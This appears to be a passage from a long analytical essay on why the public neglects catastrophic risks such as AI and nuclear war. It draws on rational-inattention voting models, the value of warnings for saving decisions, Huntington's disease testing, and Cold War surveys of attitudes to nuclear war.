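| γ | Chance that a very large electorate chooses the better option |
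|---|---|
| Between 1 and 2 | 50% |
| 2 | About 74% in Martinelli's example |
| Above 2 | Approaches 100% |

Martinelli finds the favourable cases plausible because people come across political news in daily life and need only give it a little attention. But opening a long report on AI risk takes a fixed effort, which is the kind that stops everyone from learning.

His model also makes voters far more influential than they really are. Because almost all of its elections are very close, a voter in an electorate of 130 million could have about a 1 in 14,000 chance of casting the decisive vote, compared with 1 in 60 million in 2008. With real odds, people would learn less, and the first step in learning would have to take even less effort for the majority to choose well. Voters' mistakes must also be independent. If a misleading advertisement pushes millions of people towards the same candidate,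 their errors add up instead of cancelling out. Martinelli's voters also face only one question. A real voter who has learned a little about prices and nothing about AI will help elect the candidate who is better on prices.

### Which issues voters notice

Voters have to divide their attention among many issues. Matějka and Tabellini (2021), in *Electoral Competition with Rationally Inattentive Voters*, apply Sims's theory to how voters do this. They assume that voters want to cast a meaningful vote and choose what to learn as if their own vote would decide the election. They do not try to explain why people follow politics at all.

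In the model, voters pay most attention to issues that divide them. If everyone wants the same flood barrier, two candidates who both want to win will promise roughly that barrier, so voters expect to be satisfied and have little reason to check. Small changes near the ideal height would also do them little harm. By contrast, voters in each district want a larger special grant than voters elsewhere would allow, so they expect to be disappointed and watch for any change.

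Candidates know which spending voters will notice, and they favour it. Suppose ten districts share a barrier. A candidate takes 12 from the barrier budget, which costs each district 1.2, and gives 10 to one district, while the other 2 is wasted. That district notices its grant, but nobody notices that the barrier is slightly lower. Since every district is watching for its own grant, the candidate does the same for all ten. In the model, both candidates therefore spend too little on goods that benefit everyone, raise too much money through inefficient taxes, and hand out too many special favours.

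More information can make this worse. If people can look up their own grant without reading about anyone else's, they watch their own more closely and see less of the whole. Matějka and Tabellini think the internet may have had this effect, since television news used to give people general information whether they wanted it or not. The result requires more than two groups, because with only two, each would watch the other's grants as closely as its own.

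Some of the evidence fits. Matějka and Tabellini report that Americans with extreme views on government spending, globalisation or civil rights said they followed politics more closely than others did, by 5% to 17% of the average level, depending on the issue. They also cite research showing that US senators' speeches become more divisive in election years. In a 1992 presidential campaign survey they cite, 85% of respondents knew that President Bush had a dog named Millie, but only 15% knew that both candidates supported the death penalty. The dog was more entertaining, but knowing the candidates' position on the death penalty also could not help anyone choose between them, because they agreed.

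Protection from a catastrophe is a public good, and most Americans want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. The model could therefore explain why an issue with so much public support plays so small a part in election campaigns. But in the model, people ignore a public good because they trust both candidates to provide roughly what they want. This does not fit voters who trust neither party on AI and expect to be disappointed. Their inattention is easier to explain by the lack of a candidate they would prefer.

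In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in American counties. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

Relief goes to particular places when everybody there is thinking about the disaster, while preparedness spending is spread out and people don't see when it works. The pattern is therefore what one would expect from inattentive voters, but it doesn't show why they are inattentive. Some may have found the preparedness budget too much trouble to follow, and others may have doubted that it would work. In either case, a politician who wants votes has a reason to spend on relief after a flood rather than on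 preparing for one. Human extinction would leave nobody to receive relief or to reward politicians for it.

### Data centres on the ballot

In November 2026 many Americans voted directly on a question about AI. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) gives CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states, most of which went against the data centres. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026), the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and opponents worried about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

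People may pay more attention to AI when the stakes are local. A data centre is visible and divisive, and its burdens fall on particular neighbourhoods. Matějka and Tabellini expect voters to take notice under these conditions. A single vote is also more likely to decide a local contest. In a town with 5,000 voters and a fairly close contest, Edlin and colleagues' method puts the chance at about 1 in 600.

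Even so, study would not be worthwhile for a selfish voter. If a data centre would add $3,000 to a household's bills over the years, one vote is worth $5 to the household, and a 1 in 10 chance that study would correct that vote is worth 50 cents. Most of the extra attention would have to come from conversations with neighbours, a sense of fairness or the sight of the building site.

The ballot results don't measure attention, because everyone who turns up sees the question, including people who came to vote for a senator and had never thought about data centres. A better test would compare what the same residents knew about the local proposal and about the candidates' national AI policies. The measures also had little to do with catastrophe. A resident who votes against a data centre to keep her electricity bill down may know nothing about the risk of losing control of AI, and may not need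 to in order to vote sensibly on the measure.

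## What is a warning worth to someone who cannot prevent the disaster?

A person whose vote will never decide an election still has to choose how much to save, what to study, whether to have children and where to live. A catastrophe she cannot prevent would change how those choices turn out, so a warning might help her, but, as with the flood forecast, only if it changes what she does.

### A year's savings

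Suppose a woman can spend $5,000 now or save it. The savings will be worth $7,500 to her later, unless a catastrophe comes first and makes them worthless. She puts the chance of that at 10%, so saving is worth $6,750 on average, and she saves. A perfect warning would give her a 10% chance of spending $5,000 that she would otherwise lose, so it is worth $500 to her.

Few warnings are that definite. Suppose a report persuades her that the chance is 25%. Her savings are now worth $5,625 on average, still more than $5,000, so she keeps saving. The report is worth nothing to her, even though she now believes the catastrophe is two and a half times as likely as she had thought. Saving remains the better choice until the chance passes one third.

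| Chance of catastrophe after the warning | Average gain from saving | Best choice | Benefit of having heard the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,750 | Save | $0 |
| 25% | $625 | Save | $0 |
| One third | $0 | Either | $0 |
| 50% | −$1,250 | Spend | $1,250 |
| 100% | −$5,000 | Spend | $5,000 |

If studying the subject had a 1 in 10 chance of raising her estimate to 50%, and would otherwise lower it, studying would be worth $125 to her, so she should not do it if she valued the effort at $200.

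The threshold depends on the return on her savings. If her employer matched her contribution, so that $5,000 became $15,000, she should save unless the chance of catastrophe exceeded two thirds. If the $5,000 would instead grow to only $5,600, the threshold would be about 11%, and learning that the chance was 25% would spare her an average loss of $800.

The example understates the value of warnings because it allows only two choices. Suppose she has $50,000 to divide between now and retirement, she cares a fifth as much about retirement as about the present, and each extra 1% of spending is worth the same to her however much she spends. She should save about $7,600 if the chance of catastrophe is 10% and $6,500 if it is 25%. Any change in her estimate now changes her plans a little, but if the chance is 25%, cutting her saving from $7,600 to $6,500 is worth only about $100 to her. *How much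 money should we be saving for retirement*, a post on the EA Forum, suggests a similar rule of thumb, which is to scale down retirement saving in line with the chance of a normal future and then save somewhat more than that.

The post makes an exception for people who expect AI to take their jobs soon, because they will need their savings more. A warning that AI is dangerous is therefore little help in deciding how much to save unless it specifies the danger, since extinction would make savings worthless and mass unemployment would make them more valuable.

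The value of a warning also depends on how far ahead a person is planning. If the chance of catastrophe is 2% a year, there is a 96% chance that none will come within two years, but only a 49% chance over 35 years. The same warning could therefore be a good reason to save less for old age but not to drop out of a two-year course.

Other choices are harder to value. A family that fears nuclear war can protect itself by moving away from likely targets, but moving offers no protection from human extinction. The danger might lead one couple to decide against having a child and another to have one sooner.

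### Do people plan around AI?

Many college students say they are changing their plans because of AI. In October 2025, Gallup and the Lumina Foundation surveyed 3,801 American college students, and 16% said they had changed their major because of AI. In the same survey, according to Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026), 47% had given at least a fair amount of thought to changing, as had 70% of technology students. The students came from a volunteer online panel, so these percentages may not hold for students in general. *Nearly 1 in 3 College Students Are Changing Careers Over AI* (Stillman, 2026) reports that a later survey by CNBC and SurveyMonkey found nearly one in three changing their career plans.

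These students are responding to a threat to their job prospects. Someone who leaves computer science because AI may do the work of junior programmers expects a career in something else. Their behaviour suggests that people will use information about AI when it bears on a large decision they face, as house hunters did with flood scores, but it is not evidence that the students expect a catastrophe.

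The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's *Worker survey* (2026) found that workers who worried about losing their jobs to AI expected to save less than other workers did. The difference was larger among men, people over 45, and those who had trouble affording things in 2025. This is surprising, because economists would expect workers who fear losing their jobs to save more while they can. The simplest explanation is that worried workers expected to have less money to spare. The survey recorded what people expected to save, which may differ from what they did save.

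A few people who work on AI risk have changed their plans because they expect a catastrophe. In *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*, Tangermann relays a report in The Atlantic that Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, is one of them. A quotation below the headline reads, "I just don't expect the world to be around." *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, another EA Forum post, is a personal account from the same circles. These people think about AI for a living, so their choices are weak evidence of how a nurse or an electrician would respond to the same beliefs.

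Not saving is also poor evidence of what a person believes. In Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023), Sharon Korinek, whose husband Anton is an economist who studies AI, said the couple were taking an expensive holiday instead of saving for their children's college. They were preparing for an economic upheaval that their children would survive. Elon Musk has called retirement saving irrelevant because he expects AI to make everyone rich, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*. People who expect extinction and people who expect paradise may both empty their pensions, which also makes it hard to infer fears about AI from financial markets. And some people are simply bad at saving, as *You can't really bet on doom*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, points out.

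Public warnings rarely address these choices. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that it and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The warning spread widely, but Fortune (2026) noted that Coxon did not say what ordinary people should do about it. He appealed mainly to other AI researchers, who have more influence. A reader who does not work in AI could believe the warning and still have no reason to do anything differently.

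### Judging the argument

So far the woman has known how much to raise her estimate when she hears a warning. In practice she has to judge whether the argument behind the warning is good, and she may not be able to.

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the blogger Scott Alexander describes this problem from experience. He read the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and found him obviously right. The rebuttals then seemed obviously right, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. His confusion ended when he read other cranks, who were just as persuasive but contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong. He concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, stopped trying, and accepted what professors of archaeology believed.

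A siren that sounds as often in dry years as before floods is no evidence of a flood, and the same reasoning applies to arguments. If our saver would come across a convincing argument for catastrophe 90% of the time whether or not one were coming, finding one should leave her estimate at 10%. If she would come across one only 20% of the time when no catastrophe was coming, it should raise her estimate to one third, the point at which she might stop saving. A convincing argument therefore has to be at least four and a half times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't before it gives her a reason to change her plans. Someone who has often been convinced by clever but bad arguments should doubt that a new one meets that standard.

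This is a good reason not to be moved by an argument one can't answer, and it involves no fear of the conclusion. But a person who follows this policy will ignore true warnings as readily as false ones. Alexander accepts this and is glad that some people take strange ideas seriously, because nobody else could discover that a basic belief is wrong. Following the policy also means keeping the estimate one started with, which doesn't help someone who has never had one.

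People could get a warning from experts. The philosopher John Hardwig argues in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that a layperson can have good reason to believe something without having any of the evidence for it, if she has good reason to think that someone else does. She may lack the training to gather, assess or even understand that evidence. If she insists on thinking for herself about everything, her beliefs will be cruder and less reliable. Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself. On this view, a person who accepts what researchers believe about AI risk, without ever having read an argument about it, has not neglected anything she ought to have done.

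But the researchers disagree. Hardwig mentions the patient who receives conflicting medical opinions, and calls the problem of finding the best expert "often excruciating". He still holds that the patient should not read up on the illness and diagnose himself, which leaves the patient without a way to choose between the opinions.

Disagreement matters less when every expert's view supports the same choice. The median and mean estimates in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 5% and 16.2%, are both well below one third, so our saver can keep saving without deciding which to believe. Now suppose she trusts two experts equally, and one puts the chance at 5% and the other at 60%. Their average is 32.5%, just below one third, so she should still save. But if she could find out which expert was right, there is a 50% chance it would be the one who said 60%. She would then stop saving and avoid an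 average loss of $2,000. Knowing whom to believe would therefore be worth $1,000 to her, twice as much as the perfect warning when she put the chance at 10%.

It is also unclear whether anyone is an expert on this subject in Hardwig's sense, meaning someone whose long inquiry makes them less likely to be wrong. That kind of expertise requires a question that inquiry can settle. AI researchers know a great deal about building AI systems, but they have no record of other civilisations doing so from which to estimate the risk of disaster. Their forecasts have also varied with how the question was asked. In a survey of 352 researchers published in 2017, one wording of a question about when machines would outperform people at all work produced a forecast of 121 years, and another produced 44. Part of the gap may come from the order of the questions, since the group with the longer forecast had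 just been asked about a series of individual occupations, but a layperson who wanted to defer to these researchers would not have known which number to adopt.

### Waiting for an alarm

Someone who can't judge the arguments, and can't yet act on them, might sensibly wait until the danger is obvious. This strategy depends on an alarm reliably coming in time.

Suppose a household can spend 20 to carry its furniture upstairs and avoid 200 of flood damage. If the chance of a flood in a given year is 5%, moving the furniture every year would cost more than it saves, so the household loses nothing by waiting for a siren. If the chance is 30%, moving it every year brings an average gain of 40 a year. Waiting for a siren with no false alarms would bring 54 if it sounded in time before every flood. If the siren missed more than about a quarter of floods, waiting would bring less than 40, and the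 household should move the furniture without waiting.

In *A New Standard of News Quality*, the political scientist John Zaller (2003) argues that people can be good citizens while waiting to be alerted. He thinks it is unrealistic to expect everyone to follow all the major issues. Borrowing an image from the historian Michael Schudson, he compares citizens to parents at a swimming pool, who look idle but are ready to jump in if a child is in trouble. He therefore thinks the news should work like a burglar alarm. It should leave people alone most of the time, but give urgent problems coverage so loud, dramatic and widespread that hardly anyone can miss it.

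One objection is that reporters would wait until a small problem had become a disaster. Zaller replies that they should look for small problems and publicise them early. But he also accepts that they must choose which problems to report, because the audience would stop listening if they reported them all. W. Lance Bennett's reply to Zaller is titled *The Burglar Alarm That Just Keeps Ringing*, and an alarm that rings constantly is worth as little as the siren that sounded in half of all dry years.

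Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that AI will produce a usable alarm at all. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) describes a 1968 experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. A student alone reacted 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky infers that people hesitate because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

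With artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, he expects only ambiguous warning signs. Even the people closest to a technology can misjudge how near it is. Wilbur Wright thought in 1901 that nobody would fly a powered aircraft for another half century, but he and his brother did it two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% sure in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and in 1942 he oversaw one that did. When a machine passes a milestone, people can always conclude that the task was easier than it looked, as many did when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997.

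His prediction about milestones has held up well. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an explainer on the idea, lists feats that people once proposed as signs that general AI was near, including winning at Go, driving a car and passing a Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge cannot distinguish from a human's). AI has since achieved them, but none of them led to broad agreement that general AI was near.

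Coxon's resignation came closer to an alarm of Yudkowsky's kind. Lichtenberg (2026) observes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had said much the same before without the same effect. A journalist quoted in Fortune noted that Coxon had revealed no private information about either company. The warning therefore added little evidence, but a great many people saw it and knew that others had seen it. It might have made worry about AI more respectable. As a reader of Yudkowsky's essay commented, fire alarms also work because people have practised leaving the building since childhood. People have not practised a response to a warning about AI.

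Yudkowsky was writing mainly for AI researchers who thought it too early to work on safety. For them, a late alarm could be disastrous, because the work may take decades. He cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example that if aliens were due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. The argument is weaker for someone who can only adjust her savings. If she hears the alarm a year late, she has wasted $5,000. She can reasonably wait if she has some idea of what she is waiting for. Yudkowsky suggests asking people who want to wait what they will do and when, and suspects that most have no such plan.

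### A perfect warning that few people want

Huntington's disease is a rare case in which people can get a perfect warning of a disaster they cannot prevent. This inherited brain disorder usually begins between the ages of 30 and 50 and kills about 20 years later. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of carrying the gene, and everyone who carries it eventually falls ill. A blood test has been available since 1993. *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) examines who took the test at a time when there was no cure.

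The study followed 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who were at risk and had not been tested when they joined. Over ten years, about 7% took the test, and only about 5% did so before they had any symptoms. The laboratory charged $200 to $300 for the test, and counselling might double the cost.

A warning can evidently change people's life plans even when there is no remedy. People who knew they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as those who knew they did not, and much more likely to make a major change to their finances. They were also more likely to become pregnant, perhaps because they wanted children while they were well, though this finding rests on few cases. In *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (2012), the same researchers found that people with a shorter life expectancy because of the disease completed less education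 and job training.

If the test was useful and cheap, the practical reasons for ignoring a danger do not explain why so few people took it. Asked about possible reasons, 20% of participants called the financial cost important and 8% the time, while 60% said they preferred to live with uncertainty. Testing was only slightly more common in Canada, where people had less reason to worry about losing their insurance. In another group, 75% of untested patients who noticed symptoms then took the test. The test required as much effort and money as before and could only confirm what they already knew, but they no longer had any hope to lose by taking it.

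Untested people were also far too optimistic. Among those whose symptoms made doctors at least 99% sure that they had the disease, the average person put the chance at 52%, and 11% saw no chance at all. They mostly lived as though they were healthy. At a 90% risk, living that way would make sense only if planning wrongly for illness, for example by retiring too early, were at least nine times as bad as planning wrongly for health. When the researchers asked 300 members of the public whether they would rather retire too early or too late, the answers split evenly.

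Oster and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which people enjoy looking forward to a healthy future and can believe in one as long as they have not taken the test. Let p be the chance of carrying the gene, Ω (omega) the loss from falling ill after planning for health, δ (delta) the weight a person gives to pleasant expectations, and C the cost of the test. For someone who would otherwise live as if healthy, the test is worth

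p × (Ω − δ) − C.

The scale runs from 0, for a person who is ill and planned for illness, to 1, for a person who is healthy and planned for health. Suppose p is 50%, Ω is 0.5 and the test is free. The test is worth 0.25 to someone who cares only about making the right plans. If δ is 0.4, its value drops to 0.05, and a small inconvenience could put the person off. If δ is 0.6, the value is −0.05, and the person would refuse the test even though it is free. The model also explains why people with symptoms were more likely to get tested, because the higher their risk, the more they lose by planning as if they were healthy.

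Oster and colleagues conclude that people who avoid the test are not making a mistake, because they are giving up better plans in exchange for happier years, and that others should be careful not to reveal the result to them. That conclusion depends on the model as well as the data. The researchers acknowledge that a rival model of wishful thinking fits almost as well, and a person who drifts into a comforting belief has not weighed the consequences. The conclusion also covers only what is best for the person concerned, but other people have a stake in the result when the disease is contagious, as HIV is. In a Malawi study that Oster and colleagues cite, 20% of people did not collect their HIV test results even when researchers would have paid them to do so, which is a clearer case of refusing free information than avoiding the Huntington's test.

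Unlike this test, a warning about AI is neither certain nor personal. Oster and colleagues suggest that people might be more willing to take a less accurate test, because it would leave them some room to hope. Someone who hears that the chance of a catastrophe is 25% can still look forward to her retirement, and if her savings are like those in the example, she is right to keep saving for it.

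## Was the public's calm about nuclear war denial or a sense of powerlessness?

In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), the psychologist Susan Fiske compares the average American facing the threat of nuclear war to a friend with cancer who has a one in three chance of dying from it. The friend understands the diagnosis and believes she can do nothing to change the odds. If someone asks, she says she is afraid, but she seldom worries, doesn't seek support or join any organisation, and goes on with her normal life. Some people call her brave and adaptable, while others say she is denying reality.

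### Beliefs, feelings and actions

Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies from 1945 to the mid-1980s, mostly surveys of adults. On average, people in a Pittsburgh sample put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at one third, and people in a Chicago sample at one half. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor, up from about 40% in the 1950s. Fiske concludes that people were in effect giving themselves about one chance in three of dying in a nuclear attack.

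When researchers asked how they felt about nuclear war, people mentioned fear, terror and worry, but most of them rarely thought about it. About 77% supported a freeze in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop building up their nuclear arsenals. Yet most people never wrote to a representative, gave money to an antinuclear group or signed a petition. In this sense they neglected the danger, although they knew about it and wanted their government to reduce it.

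Fiske accepts that most people would be very upset by a cancer diagnosis with these odds. One difference is that the risk of war was spread over a lifetime. A one-third chance over 40 years is about 1% a year, similar to the flood risk that many homeowners leave uninsured.

Expecting a disaster is also different from worrying about it. Powell describes a 1986 analysis of surveys of American high school seniors in which Greg Diamond and Jared Bachman distinguished "nuclear concern" (frequent worry) from "nuclear despair" (expecting annihilation). The two had different patterns of answers.

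### Numb or powerless

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who had interviewed survivors of Hiroshima, thought that people deadened their feelings because they could not bear what they knew. He called this psychic numbing. In a conversation with Carroll about the war in Ukraine, he defines it as "a diminished capacity or inclination to feel". Boyer (1984) explains in *From Activism to Apathy* that, on this view, people can accept their own deaths because they expect their children, their work or at least nature to outlast them. A nuclear war might leave nothing, so people push the thought of it away.

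*Scared stiff*, a 1986 Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article advising peace activists, defends this view by ruling out apathy and terror. Polls showed that Americans knew the threat was dire, so they were not apathetic. Adults reported little fear, so terror was not paralysing them either. The article concludes that they must have been making an effort not to care.

Fiske suggests that people may instead have been frightened when reminded of nuclear war but mostly thought about other things because they saw nothing they could do. Most people had little sense of political efficacy, the belief that one's political actions can make a difference. They also paid little attention to politics in general and rarely did more than vote, so their inaction on nuclear war needed no special explanation. Fiske warns that psychologists who campaigned against nuclear weapons could easily assume that everyone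 else felt the same urgency but had suppressed it.

The two explanations imply different judgements about whether inaction was rational. *Scared stiff* calls it "objectively irrational" and quotes the campaigner Helen Caldicott, who asked why parents bother with their children's teeth if the children are not going to survive. But if the chance of war is one third, the children will probably survive and need their teeth. Fiske argues that calm and inaction are not irrational if people are right that their activism would have no effect. As with voting, this defence is weaker for altruists, for whom even a tiny chance of preventing a war could be worth the effort.

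Surveys alone cannot rule out numbing, because numb people would also report little worry. Lifton says that complacency about nuclear weapons "is never as great as it may appear". Clinicians found deep fear in some people, but Fiske points out that someone who seeks out a therapist known as a peace activist is hardly typical. She thought researchers needed to interview representative samples in depth, which apparently nobody had done.

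### Why concern rose and fell

The historian Boyer objects that numbing does not fully explain why Americans cycled between alarm and calm. In 1959, 64% of them named war, especially nuclear war, as the nation's most urgent problem, but by 1965 only 16% did. The bomb was no less horrible in 1965, so horror alone cannot explain the drop. Powerlessness cannot explain it either, since an individual citizen had about as little influence over nuclear weapons in both years.

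Boyer also thinks war came to seem less likely after a 1963 treaty banned all nuclear tests except underground ones and relations with the Soviet Union improved. That belief was partly reasonable, although both countries kept developing their weapons and the United States carried out more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before. Underground tests also gave television little to show. Meanwhile, officials promised cheap power and medical wonders from peaceful nuclear energy, and strategists argued that the weapons would prevent war.

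Then the Vietnam War took most of the public's attention. When Gallup asked in 1969 for the two or three most important problems facing the country, 63% mentioned Vietnam and 2% mentioned the danger of nuclear war.

Even antinuclear campaigners shifted their attention. In July 1966 the board of their most important organisation, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), dealt with disarmament, nuclear tests and the spread of nuclear weapons as a single item, the ninth on a long agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters. The board agreed that Vietnam had to come first until the war ended, and in 1969 SANE dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name. The campaigners made this choice because their time was limited and the war was already killing people, not because they were numb or resigned.

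Boyer argues that political events encourage numbing at some times and counteract it at others. Lifton similarly says that protest movements help people break out of it and that authorities may encourage it. In *Images of Nuclear War and Human Destruction* (1987), he describes a panel that American officials set up in 1956. The panel worried that awareness of annihilation weakened support for policies that risked nuclear war, and recommended calm public discussion with fewer images of disaster. Little came of this plan, so it is not evidence of what kept the public calm. If numbing strengthens and weakens with events, it can fit any level of public concern, but the events then explain that concern more than numbing does.

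### Activists and survivalists

A better way to compare the explanations is to ask how people who took action differed from everyone else. In 1983 Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw compared antinuclear activists, the general public and survivalists, who built shelters, stored food and water, or planned their family's evacuation. The table combines their results with Fiske's findings on the average person.

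| Group | Can citizens prevent nuclear war? | Could they survive it? | How much do they worry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people | No | No | Seldom |
| Antinuclear activists | Yes | No | More than most people |
| Survivalists | No | Yes | Little |

This is roughly what the practical reasons for neglect predict. Activists believed they could influence the shared risk, survivalists believed they could protect themselves, and people who believed neither did nothing.

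Belief in protection had once been more common. In the early 1950s, 68% of Americans thought the military would protect them completely or at least prevent heavy damage. In 1961, after President Kennedy urged people to prepare shelters, the government received so many panicky requests that it distributed 35 million copies of a civil defence booklet. People evidently wanted information when they thought it might save them, although a crisis over Berlin had also made war seem more likely.

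Activists also spent more time thinking about nuclear war, several minutes a day, and pictured it in concrete detail, with screaming people and burning buildings. Other people mostly described it in abstract terms and focused on material damage. Activists had more support from family and friends, and tended to be active in other causes. But their opinions about nuclear weapons were only somewhat stronger than most Americans'.

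Tyler and McGraw's activists believed that citizens working together could change what governments did. In Downs's theory of voting, this belief would give a selfish person no more reason to join, because it concerns the group's influence rather than the individual's. Yet *Social movements and collective behavior*, a review of research on protest, reports that belief in the success of joint action is one of the main predictors of taking part. People may therefore stay inactive because they think the whole cause is hopeless, without ever estimating their own contribution. The activists also tended to feel that citizens had a moral duty to prevent nuclear war, even though they blamed governments for the danger.

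These comparisons don't show whether a sense of influence leads to activism or follows from it. Someone who goes to a rally with a friend may come home feeling more powerful. *Scared stiff* argues that action often comes first, and notes that people are more likely to read a leaflet after signing the petition than before. Feeling powerless can also be convenient for someone who doesn't want to think about the danger. In that case numbing would produce the sense of powerlessness, but a survey would record only the powerlessness.

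An experiment can partly avoid this problem. The University of Connecticut thesis *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war* tested messages designed to raise people's sense of efficacy, frighten them or inform them. Frightening messages increased activism among women but reduced it among men. A statistical model of the same data linked both denial and people's sense of power over political events to their intentions to act. Both explanations may therefore be partly right, though such a model depends on assumptions about what causes what.

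### An audience of 80 million

In November 1983 the ABC television network broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the United States. More than 80 million Americans watched it (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986, *Before and after the day after*). Activists hoped its vivid images would rouse the public, and researchers ran dozens of studies to see whether they did.

Fiske found that the film's main effect was to make people think more about nuclear war. Afterwards they were also far less likely to say that they put it out of their minds, so the film did not simply make them more numb. But people who had not watched it also thought about nuclear war more, which suggests that the publicity mattered more than the film. The effect faded after several weeks.

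People also became more pessimistic about food, medical care and their own survival, but Fiske found no effect on their views about arms control or defence spending. Most already supported a freeze, so the film had little room to increase that support. The White House and Congress did not receive a flood of letters, though some people contacted antinuclear groups, mainly to ask for information. The film had shown the effects of a war without showing viewers how they could help prevent one.

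Fiske also reported no effect on people's sense of political influence, but Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found a decline in a related measure. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. People's sense of personal efficacy had fallen and they felt more passive about nuclear war, but they were more likely to say they intended to do something about it, especially if they had seen the film.

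Participants in Schofield and Pavelchak's study felt less powerful but more willing to act, which is some evidence against the view that powerlessness alone kept people inactive. A reminder of the danger may make people more willing to act for a while even if it also makes them less hopeful. However, the study measured intentions, and many participants may never have carried them out.

The Connecticut thesis found no effects of watching the film, but people who felt they had more control over political events were more likely to watch it. This is consistent with rational inattention, since information is worth more to people who think they can use it. It also means viewers may have differed from other people before the broadcast.

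President Reagan saw the film before the public did, and Craig (2023) argues in *The Day After* that the film was one of several events that autumn that led Reagan to reverse his rhetoric and policy. Lifton gives a similar Soviet example. Yevgeniy Chazov, a cardiologist in the international physicians' movement against nuclear war, passed the movement's research on to his friend Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader. These influences are hard to separate from everything else that affected the two men, but they suggest that campaigners were not entirely powerless. Fiske thought nobody really knew whether citizens' action would help prevent a nuclear war.

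### What later research adds

The combination of concern and inaction has outlasted the Cold War. In *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)*, 45.5% of participants agreed that the chances of a nuclear war in their lifetime were very high, and 67.3% agreed that eliminating the possibility, at any price, should be everyone's highest priority. Yet Meyer describes a march to a nuclear weapons plant in Oak Ridge, on the eve of a Hiroshima anniversary, that seems to have drawn at most a couple of dozen people.

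Researchers have not settled why the public was calm about nuclear war. Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026), including Fiske, screened 18,505 records for *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* and kept 256 articles published between 1987 and January 2024. Most appeared around the end of the Cold War or after 2020, and the recent ones deal largely with whether people approve of using nuclear weapons. Of the 483 authors, 84% had published only one of these articles. Kause and colleagues conclude that the subject does not yet have a coherent research community.

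Only 22% of the articles used samples representative of the general population, and only nine studied activists. Psychic numbing was one of many theories the articles mentioned, and some used it to explain the separate problem of why people are insensitive to the number of deaths a nuclear weapon would cause.

Some measures also make it hard to tell denial from a sense of powerlessness. Kause and colleagues describe a psychic numbing scale whose questions include whether people try to learn about nuclear war and whether they discuss their feelings about it or block them. A person who reads nothing about nuclear war because she thinks she can't prevent it would score as partly numb.

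### How far the comparison with AI goes

The public has responded to AI in a similar way. Most Americans now say they are concerned about AI and support strict rules for it, but they give it low priority when they vote. One person has little influence over either danger. Prices and the war with Iran compete with AI for attention, as the Vietnam War once competed with the bomb. The promised benefits of AI may also calm people more than those of nuclear power did, because people use AI themselves, whereas few Americans in the 1960s had any direct experience of nuclear power.

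The comparison between nuclear war and AI is weaker on what people believe. By the 1980s, Americans largely agreed that a nuclear war would be devastating, and Hiroshima had shown what a single bomb could do. Someone who stays calm about AI may doubt that it could kill everyone, and so have no unbearable knowledge to suppress and no reason to feel powerless. Researchers would have to establish that she believes in the danger before they could test whether numbing or powerlessness explains her calm.

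AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who controls it. Governments owned the warheads, and a citizen could influence them only through politics. Companies develop the most advanced AI, and they need employees, customers, investors and sites for their data centres. A single customer matters very little to them, but a skilled engineer or a town council may have more influence over AI than almost any private citizen had over nuclear weapons.

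## What kinds of neglect can these reasons not explain?

If people neglected dangers only because attention takes effort and they have little influence, they would rarely look for information about a danger they could not reduce. They would not refuse that information when it was free and took no effort, because useless information does no harm. They would also be unsure whether the danger was real, rather than certain that it was imaginary, because not looking would give them no reason to be certain. In the town by the river, a resident with no working barrier would never download the report, but she wouldn't mind if a neighbour told her what was in it. If asked whether the river was dangerous, she would say she didn't know.

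### Following news that has no use

People look for a lot of information they can't use. Golman and colleagues cite experiments in which people paid for apparently useless information. They also describe investors who, when the stock market had risen, logged in to their accounts several times over a weekend, although the market was closed and they could learn nothing new after the first login. Kelly and Sharot (2021), in *Individual differences in information-seeking*, cite a survey in which about half of people wanted to know the estimated global temperature in 2100, which few of them could use.

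*The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* (Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2021) found that people were more inclined to get information that seemed important, even when it could not help them decide anything. They were also more inclined to get it when the question had come up recently and when they expected good news.

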